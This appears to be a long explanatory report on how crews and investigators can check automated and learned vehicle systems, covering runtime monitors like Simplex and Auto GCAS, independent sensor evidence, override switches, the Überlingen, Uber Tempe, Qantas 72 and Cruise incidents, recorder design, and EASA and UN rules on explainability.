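In *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, Pritchett and Ockerman (2016) asked pilots to quickly evaluate automatically generated emergency plans, some of which gave reasons for critical actions. The reasons improved some aspects of the pilots' thinking about the plans. Sadler's pilots were also short of time, but reasons made no noticeable difference to how often they checked. This may be because the tasks differed. Pritchett and Ockerman's pilots had to judge a plan, so the reasons were directly useful, while Sadler's pilots had to land six aircraft, and the reasons were extra reading about recommendations they mostly intended to accept.

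Pilots in Zhang's study decided faster with recommendations when the system had been supporting them since before the emergency. In the Daphne experiments with simulated spacecraft faults, detailed explanations helped most when the cause of the fault was unclear and people had a reason to examine the explanations. So explanations seem most likely to improve a decision when the person has to evaluate the advice anyway, has time to do so, and can compare the reasons with something they already know or can quickly look up.

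An explanation is more likely to raise trust and do nothing else when it comes with a finished recommendation, the risk looks low and other work is waiting. NASA's pilots often worked under these conditions. Their higher trust did no visible harm because the planner's advice was good. But they would have trusted the planner just as much if it had been using the wrong weather data, unless the explanation had revealed the mistake.

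## What can a crew check when it cannot check the reasons?

A pilot who doesn't know why a computer chose a descent can still compare the altimeter with the chart and see whether the aircraft will clear the mountains. Bainbridge thought that a person monitoring a computer could do little more than judge whether its decisions looked acceptable. Engineers can make part of this judgement exact by setting limits for the vehicle, such as a minimum distance from the ground, and having a runtime monitor check every command against them, whatever the reason for the command. The crew can make similar checks with instruments that the AI doesn't control.

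### How a runtime monitor decides when to take over

The classic design for a runtime monitor is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command. The monitor calculates where the command would put the vehicle a moment later, and whether a simple backup controller could still keep it safe from there. If it could, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch discards the command and gives control to the backup, which might just apply the brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

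The monitor needs no information about how the complex controller works, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Engineers can verify the small programs around a neural network and later replace the network without repeating the proof. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 also uses this idea. It runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the older 747, and the second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

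The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no amount of braking can save it. The monitor therefore has to act while the car can still stop, at a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes work, *a* the deceleration and *m* a safety margin. For a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 5 metres,

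*d* = 4 + 33.3 + 5 ≈ 42 metres

The network keeps control while the obstacle is farther away than this. At 42 metres the monitor brakes, whatever the network has commanded. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake at the last check before the 42-metre line and not at the first one after it. The distance depends heavily on the conditions:

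| Situation | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| Example above | 42 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 58 m |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 59 m |
| Speed of 40 m/s | 146 m |

A driver can learn this rule before the journey. When the monitor brakes, the rule also accurately explains the braking, but not why the network was still driving towards the obstacle.

Engineers normally verify the backup in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this isn't necessary. The monitor can check each new backup plan as the vehicle moves. If a plan fails, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In a case study with simulated groups of F-16 fighters, this method prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes issued unsafe commands.

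### What the monitor leaves open

The guarantee is only as reliable as the numbers in the formula. If the monitor assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared and a wet road allows only 4, the car in the example will hit the obstacle at nearly 10 metres per second (35 km/h). *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that a switching rule depends on how well engineers know the conditions from which the backup can recover. If they overestimate the range of those conditions, the monitor acts too late, and if they underestimate it, the monitor keeps interrupting a controller that is working properly.

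A monitor also can't react to a hazard it doesn't sense. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for driving networks that looks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can prove that its conventional algorithm will detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. Low obstacles therefore have to be closer for detection to be guaranteed. Suppose the proof covers a half-metre-high obstacle only up to 30 metres away. The car in the example needs 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it would have to slow to about 16 metres per second to have the guarantee.

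This monitor detects obstacles but does not identify them, and it can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. It can therefore make the car drive badly even when the network has made no mistake. Bansal and colleagues propose letting the network suggest a second command before the monitor brakes. They would also let the monitor use the network's lane detection, although safety standards normally forbid this. They prove that these changes preserve the guarantee under certain conditions, such as when lane detection and obstacle detection are independent. But they count two functions as independent if neither depends on the other's output. Both could still use the same camera, so low sun could disrupt both at once.

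Other failures don't break any limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly check for collisions, the edges of the road and whether a manoeuvre is feasible, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. An ambulance could drive safely to the wrong hospital, and the monitor would approve every command.

The backup can be dangerous too. The car in the example stops within 33 metres once it brakes. Suppose a lorry follows 25 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The lorry needs 70 metres to stop and has only 58, so it hits the car. An aircraft can't stop, and its backup may have to choose between dangers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might cross into forbidden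 airspace to avoid the ground.

The monitor can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee no longer holds if the backup or the switching program doesn't run correctly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats monitors as a complement to testing and verification where engineers can't fully verify a learned system.

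### A monitor that watches the pilot

One of the most thoroughly tested runtime monitors aboard crewed aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It is conventional software that supervises the pilot, who takes the place of the complex controller. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

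Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and a stored terrain map to predict the path of an emergency pull-up. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The manoeuvre is always the same on the F-16, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

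Auto GCAS was designed first to do no harm, second to avoid interfering with the mission, and third to prevent collisions. It therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, and they would then lose the protection altogether.

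To find out which automatic pull-ups pilots would consider needless, researchers had them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The pilots then rated their anxiety and whether they had pulled up too early or too late. The resulting rule allows Auto GCAS to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a pull-up would be too late. In that time, an aircraft at 400 knots covers about 310 metres, and a spoken message could contain only three or four words. The pilot sees two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display instead of getting an explanation. The marks move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to act. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.

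Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. That is a strong result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560. He also describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The student's F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or Auto GCAS had recovered it until they watched the recording after the flight. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes what appears to be the same flight and adds that the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so he and the system both contributed.

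Counts of the pilots saved differ slightly, mainly because they come from different dates. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and it has already passed that number. The counts are probably close to correct, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering alone, though it is harder to be sure about a pilot who was only distracted. More aircraft are to get the system, including US Navy Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

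Pilots did not like the idea of the Air Force's collision avoidance system at first. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the most important reason for trusting it was that it didn't raise false alarms. The pilots also valued its record in tests, the marks on the display and the familiar manoeuvre. Test pilots had seen the system work many times, but only about 12% of the 142 Air Force fighter pilots in an online survey had experienced an activation. The rest had to rely on training and on what they had heard.

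*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that F-16 pilots interviewed during the study's first year generally trusted Auto GCAS about as much as it deserved. They kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on the hardware. But the researchers also found that pilots who can see from the marks on the display exactly how close the system is to acting may fly lower than before, using up some of the safety it provides. Lyons and colleagues had raised the same concern. Information that makes a system easier to predict can therefore also encourage people to rely on it routinely.

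### Evidence the system does not control

A monitor checks only the limits engineers chose in advance. For anything else, the crew needs its own evidence, which helps most when it is unlikely to be wrong at the same time as the AI.

Raw instrument readings are the simplest evidence a crew can check. If a computer combines several sensors into one recommendation, a pilot who can see the separate readings may notice that one makes no sense. But several copies of the same sensor can fail together. Air France 447 had three sets of pitot probes, and ice could block more than one because they worked in the same way and flew through the same air. The procedure for unreliable airspeed uses nose angle and engine thrust instead. When both are known, the aircraft settles at a roughly known speed, whatever the probes indicate. Similarly, a ship's officer can check a satellite position against the depth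 of the water or the radar distance to a headland.

When two sensors disagree, the crew can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. On the Lion Air flight, comparing the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors would have been enough to stop MCAS from acting, but it wouldn't have given the pilots the true angle. A third sensor allows a majority vote, as long as two of them don't fail in the same way.

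Engineers can also build a second system that does the same job differently. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For learned systems, Bansal and colleagues recommend different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical copies are vulnerable to the same faults.

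Neural networks with different designs may still make the same errors if their training data are similar. Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is of a kind that hardly appears in either set of training data, such as someone carrying a mattress. If each network misses 80% of these pedestrians and one in 5,000 of the others, it still misses about one in 1,000 overall, but both networks miss the same pedestrian about one time in 1,560. That is 640 times as often as with independent errors.

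When one of these networks misses a pedestrian, the other does too in almost two cases out of three, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem to a driver whose car has both. A radar return or a look through the windscreen would be a better check. Different sensors can still share a weakness, since thick fog affects a camera, a lidar and the driver's eyes.

### Überlingen, 2002

Independent evidence creates a problem when it contradicts the system and the crew has no time to find out which is right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed near Überlingen. Both had the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), conventional software that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest.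 If a collision seems likely, a voice instructs each crew to climb or descend, and the two units coordinate so that the aircraft move apart.

The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The 757's pilots followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

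The two aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. Under TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended, while under the controller's instructions the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

There was time for an explanation such as "Climb, the other aircraft is descending", which takes less than 3 seconds to say and might have changed the Tupolev crew's decision. But the controller had also given the crew a plausible reason by mentioning conflicting traffic. They would still have had only about half a minute, at night, to decide which explanation to believe, without knowing what the other crew would do.

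German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The main remedy was an international rule that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, controllers must stop giving that aircraft conflicting ones. A few warnings, including those for a stall or nearby ground, take priority over TCAS. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply.

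TCAS was a sensible choice for this rule because it has information that the controller lacks, including what the other aircraft's unit has instructed. The rule also means that pilots will follow TCAS on the rare occasions when it is wrong. Before giving a learned system the same priority, engineers would need evidence that it is right more often than the crew when the two disagree. Its average accuracy wouldn't show this, because most decisions are easy and undisputed.

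### When switching the system off is safe

A crew that distrusts a system may want to switch it off. Regulators often require an override, but whether it is safe to use depends on what controls the vehicle afterwards.

The F-16 has both kinds of system. If the pilot switches off Auto GCAS, the aircraft flies as before but without automatic protection against hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to switch it off made pilots trust the system more. The flight-control computers, however, have to correct the aircraft's movements continuously, because designers made it aerodynamically unstable to help it turn quickly. If an unwanted movement of the nose doubled every quarter of a second without them, one degree would become 16 degrees in a second, before most pilots had finished reacting. The aircraft has no mechanical backup controls, so the pilot can't fly it without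 the computers.

The 737 MAX is between these extremes. Its cut-out switches stop MCAS, but they also disable the electric trim that pilots use to correct its effects. The crew then has to trim with a hand wheel, which can be very hard to turn at high speed. The Lion Air crew that landed safely used these switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them too, but could not trim the aircraft by hand. The recordings show the electric trim working again later, presumably because the crew had turned it back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

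| What the crew switches off | What is left |
|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on an F-16 | The same aircraft without ground protection |
| Stabilizer trim on a 737 MAX | A hand wheel that may be too heavy to turn |
| Flight-control computers on an F-16 | An aircraft that nobody can control |
| The network in a car with a runtime monitor | A backup that may only be able to brake |
| The runtime monitor in the same car | A network with nothing to check it |

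The last two rows show why a switch labelled "AI off" could be dangerous. A driver who saw the car brake for no apparent reason might blame the network and press the switch. If the switch also disabled the monitor, the driver would lose automatic braking. If it disabled only the monitor, the network the driver blamed would be driving unsupervised.

The timing of an override also matters. A driver can safely switch off automatic steering on a straight road with both hands on the wheel, but doing so halfway round a fast bend leaves perhaps a second to take over. The opposite danger is that the system keeps working against a pilot who thinks he has overridden it, as happened on the Interflug flight over Moscow. After the fatal A300 crash, which involved the same kind of conflict, engineers reprogrammed the A300's autopilot to respond to the pilot's manual control.

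Crews can learn most of this in simulator training, where an instructor can switch off each system and let them feel the result. Designers can help by letting crews override one function at a time. With a separate control for the radio, the pilots of the King Air over Colorado could have let Autoland keep flying while they told the controller they were conscious.

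## Can the decision be reconstructed afterwards?

After a vehicle has landed, stopped or crashed, investigators can spend months studying a decision its automatic systems made in a tenth of a second, as long as something aboard recorded enough of it. Their findings come too late for the crew involved, but later crews benefit from better procedures, training and software.

### What a replay needs

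The most direct method is replay. Engineers run the same software on the same inputs and see whether it issues the same commands. For a learned system, they need a record of six things:

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, with arrival times | Engineers otherwise have to guess what the system received and when |
| Software and model version | An updated network may decide differently |
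| Random seeds | Alpamayo-R1 refines random numbers into a path, so the same images can give different paths |
| Internal state at the start | The system may depend on what it stored earlier, such as an object's past positions |
| Commands | Engineers have nothing else to compare the replay with |
| Crew actions | A turn may have come from the driver's hands |

Even with all of these, a replay may not match exactly. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then changes the total slightly. This rarely matters, but it could change a close decision about whether to brake. Engineers can keep the order the same on every run, but this usually slows the computation.

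Camera images take up most of the storage. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with three bytes per pixel, takes 6.2 million bytes. Eight cameras at 30 frames a second produce

1920 × 1080 × 3 × 8 × 30 ≈ 1.49 billion bytes per second

or about 1.5 GB a second. Thirty seconds take 45 GB and an hour takes 5.4 TB. The weights of a model like Alpamayo 1.5 would take about 22 GB at two bytes each, but the maker needs only one copy of each version and can keep it on the ground.

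Video compression could reduce the image data a hundredfold, to about 15 MB a second, by discarding detail that people hardly notice. But a faint speckle can change a network's output, so a replay from compressed video might give a different command. Engineers can avoid this by compressing the images before the network receives them, so that the recorder stores exactly what the network used. The network then receives slightly poorer images, slightly later.

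Selective logging records full images but overwrites them every 30 seconds unless a trigger, such as a sudden deceleration, causes it to save them. It therefore misses any cause that occurred more than 30 seconds before the trigger and any near miss that doesn't set off the trigger.

A recorder could also store some of the network's activations. ORION, the simulated driver from the probing experiment, has a plan of 4,096 numbers after each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number and ten decisions a second, storing all of these takes 2.6 MB a second, less than 0.2% of the camera data. Engineers who can replay the decision exactly can recompute the activations, so they don't need this record. But if they have only compressed images, the stored activations may be the best evidence of what happened inside the network.

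Replay shows that the same input gives the same output, but it doesn't explain why. A car that braked for no visible reason will do so again in the replay. Replay does let engineers run the removal tests and attribution methods described above on the decision they are investigating. But if they change something and the car brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer fits, because the cameras would have seen the road from different positions. From then on, the engineers need a simulation.

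### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The system was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB investigators used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
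|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
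| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. When the label stayed the same, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after repeatedly classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never did so with Herzberg, because Uber's design didn't allow for jaywalkers.

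Uber had programmed the delay deliberately. The software registered an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking too abruptly. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

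Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. On a rough calculation, if the car had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more, instead of 39. Police determined that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Braking that hard after a lag of 0.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph. The greater failure came earlier, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in time by braking at less than 3 metres per second squared.

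The operator had almost no way to follow this as it happened. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but not the changing labels. No alert sounded when the delay began, and the only alert that did sound left her 0.2 seconds to react. She was also streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

It is harder to say what the operator would have seen if she had been looking. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears on the video, so an attentive operator would probably have seen her sooner. The recordings were more useful for checking the operator's account. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but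 the tablet's log showed she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

Uber supplied both the data and the playback. Investigators compared the car's movements in Uber's data with records from Volvo's own modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds, and the two matched. They could not check the labels this way. Volvo's driver assistance might have provided a check, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, so its module recorded nothing. There is no sign that Uber altered the data, which were damaging to the company.

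This record explains the crash unusually well because engineers had written the most important rules, which were to discard an object's history when its label changed and to wait one second in an emergency. It doesn't show what in the lidar data led the system to classify Herzberg as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object the next. Much more of the explanation would be missing for a system that learned to plan as well as to classify.

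Tests with other software show what could have prevented the crash, but they don't fill this gap. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised system would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with 20 variations of her movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the others, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Both companies had an interest in these results.

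### Qantas flight 72, 2008

Investigators may have the recordings and the faulty part and still not find the cause. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, began sending intermittent false values. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers abruptly pushed the nose down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 119 people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling.

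The aircraft had conventional automation, and investigators could explain why it dived. The computers compared the angles of attack from the three units. If one of the two they normally used suddenly disagreed with the others, they relied on a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Airbus redesigned the rule.

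Nobody found out what triggered the false data. The unit had often labelled the value of one measurement as another, but it passed every relevant test afterwards. Investigators considered a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there wasn't enough evidence to tell. The fault had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

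The recorders also had gaps. The unit sent the angle of attack 16 times a second, but the ATSB found that the flight data recorder stored it only once a second. A false value that lasted for one transmission therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in the record. The recorder did not store the flight-control computers' pitch commands, so investigators had to infer them from the movement of the elevators. When the faulty unit marked some measurements as invalid, the recorder switched to a healthy unit and lost the evidence of the error. A second recorder, which regulations did not require, mostly kept recording data from the faulty unit, but it stored angles above 45 degrees as about 45 degrees lower than the unit had sent. The faulty unit's own memory contained no fault messages from the flight.

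Airbus could prevent a repeat of the accident without knowing the trigger, because the computers only had to reject the false data, but engineers need to know the trigger to replay a decision accurately. If a particle altered one of a neural network's weights in the onboard memory, engineers who replayed the decision with the original weights would see the network behave normally and might wrongly blame the sensors or the crew. A recorder could guard against this mistake by regularly storing a checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights that would almost certainly change if any weight did.

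### What recorders leave out

Flight recorders store only some of the data that an aircraft's computers receive. The second recorder on the Qantas flight held about 250 measurements on a 230 MB disk. The eight cameras described above would fill that disk in 0.15 seconds. Such recorders suit conventional software because engineers can compare a few hundred measurements with the software's written rules. For a network that steers by camera, they would show how the aircraft moved but not the images that led to the movement.

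Event data recorders in cars store data such as speed and braking for a short period around a crash. The UN regulation on them, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects privacy, but investigators need other evidence to link the data to a particular crash. The EU's additional rules, also on EUR-Lex, require protection against manipulation and a standard interface for retrieving the data.

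A recorder triggered only by a hard impact may also miss a crash with a pedestrian. In the Volvo, the airbag control module treated a loss of 7 mph within a second as a sudden deceleration. Hitting Herzberg slowed the car only from 39 to about 37 mph before the operator braked.

According to Doherty (2021), the UN group developing a data storage system for automated driving wanted it to record malfunctions and the status of both the driving system and the driver, in enough detail to establish the cause of any crash. UN countries adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight.

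GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that two months before the adoption, a correction to the draft proposed requiring camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. This window would have covered all of the Uber system's changing labels. But it would have missed the start of the false data on the Qantas flight, two minutes before the dive, and most of the time Uber's operator spent looking at her phone.

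The UN group has also agreed on definitions for recording detected objects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that in February the group had not settled whether the storage must resist fire, and had postponed deciding whether automated vehicles also need an event data recorder. Images and a list of detected objects would show investigators many of a network's mistakes. To find out how the network got from the images to the list, they would also need its weights and any internal state.

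The technical standard IEEE (2023) defines data for systems at Levels 3 to 5, which can drive without constant supervision under at least some conditions. Most drivers who supervise a learned system today use Level 2 assistance, so their cars fall outside these levels.

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose a recorder for robots and autonomous systems in general. It would continuously record sensor data and "relevant internal status data" so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes the device as simply a data logger, although its name suggests a record of moral reasoning. The draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) covers data from sensors and actuators (the parts that move the robot)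 and the robot's control decisions.

"Relevant" is hard to define for a learned system, because nobody knows in advance which of the millions of numbers behind a decision will matter. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues treat the box as one source of evidence within a wider investigation, which is more realistic than expecting to explain the accident from the log alone.

### Who controls the record

A complete recording is of little use if its owner doesn't disclose the important part. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet.

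Cruise had video of the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, employees described the crash to the federal road safety regulator by videoconference the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical problems stopped the part showing the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left the dragging out. The company gave the regulator the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and a further report ten days after the crash didn't mention the dragging either. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

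The maker concealed this, not the car. The car hadn't detected anyone underneath it, so its list of detected objects would presumably have omitted her too. The video was better evidence because it didn't depend on what the system had recognised. Protection against tampering wouldn't have helped, since Cruise left the video intact but omitted its most important content from the written account. Sending the raw recording to the regulator automatically would have made the omission easier to catch, but someone would still have had to watch it.

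Companies don't always watch their own recordings. Uber's test cars had an inward-facing camera, so the company could have checked afterwards whether operators were paying attention, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. One operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the car crashed on a later lap that night.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct part of an event without the maker's help, as with the King Air's route over Colorado. But they would need data from the aircraft to find out which condition engaged Autoland.

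Replaying a neural network's decision requires even more cooperation from its maker. An investigator can copy the recorded data through a standard interface, but normally only the maker has the exact software and weights needed to process it. Regulators could require makers to deposit a copy of every released version with an independent laboratory, so that investigators could replay a decision themselves without relying on the company whose system they are investigating.

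## What explanations do the rules require?

Most binding rules on automatic systems in vehicles cover what a system does and whether a person can take over, but few cover why it acted. The most detailed requirements for explanations come from EASA, the European aviation regulator, and they are still guidance.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Who gets an explanation, and when | Help to a crew in an emergency |
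|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 | No, but EASA applies it to individual products | Developers and investigators, before and after flights; pilots, in training and around some decisions | Mostly through training |
| Flight-deck rule 25.1302 | Yes, for large aeroplanes | Nobody, but behaviour must be predictable | Pilots can learn the behaviour and intervene |
| NASA's human-rating requirements | Yes, for NASA's crewed spacecraft | The crew get fault warnings and system data during the mission | Data to check, and an override |
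| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, but not directly for most vehicles | Whoever uses the system, mainly in advance | Little on why it acted |
| UN regulation on automated driving | In countries that apply it | Mainly regulators, before approval and after incidents | Little on why it acted |
| Maritime code for autonomous ships | Voluntary at first | Mainly the ship's operators, through alerts | Alerts and a means to intervene |
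| IEEE 7001 | No | Five groups, each on its own scale | Possible at the higher levels |

### EASA's levels of AI

In Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The explanation a pilot needs depends on the level:

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what a person perceives | Pointing out nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing display rules |
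| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggesting the best diversion | Needed to support the decision |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned in advance | Setting up the aircraft for an approach | Needed, but must not take too much effort to absorb |
| 2B | Shares tasks and can reassign them | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Needed for agreeing on a plan |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Needed for deciding when to override |
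| 3B | Acts with no person involved | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

A paper that EASA presented in September 2026 also lists Level 0, for systems that process information without a link to a decision. At Level 2 the pilot can override the system at any time and remains accountable for the flight. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and EASA expects to need new guidance on who is accountable.

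The levels depend on what designers intend, which may not match who is aboard. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so it does not apply to Garmin's Autoland. But a machine-learning system built for the same purpose, to fly when nobody aboard can, might well count as Level 3B. Its maker would then not have to provide any explanation in flight. The two pilots aboard the King Air over Colorado, however, were conscious and badly needed an explanation.

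EASA also restricts which learned systems it will certify. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For now, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled examples only if they are graded C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data only if they are graded D. It therefore keeps learned systems out of the most dangerous functions rather than requiring explanations from them.

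### Explanations for developers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to know how the model works inside, from pilots and other end users, who need information that fits their current task.

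For engineers and investigators, EASA's list of purposes includes finding errors and bias, and establishing causal relationships between the model's input and its output, which is the purpose closest to faithfulness. That purpose is not on the list for pilots, which begins with building trust, followed by anticipating what the system will do and understanding its decisions. EASA does recognise that a good explanation can lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

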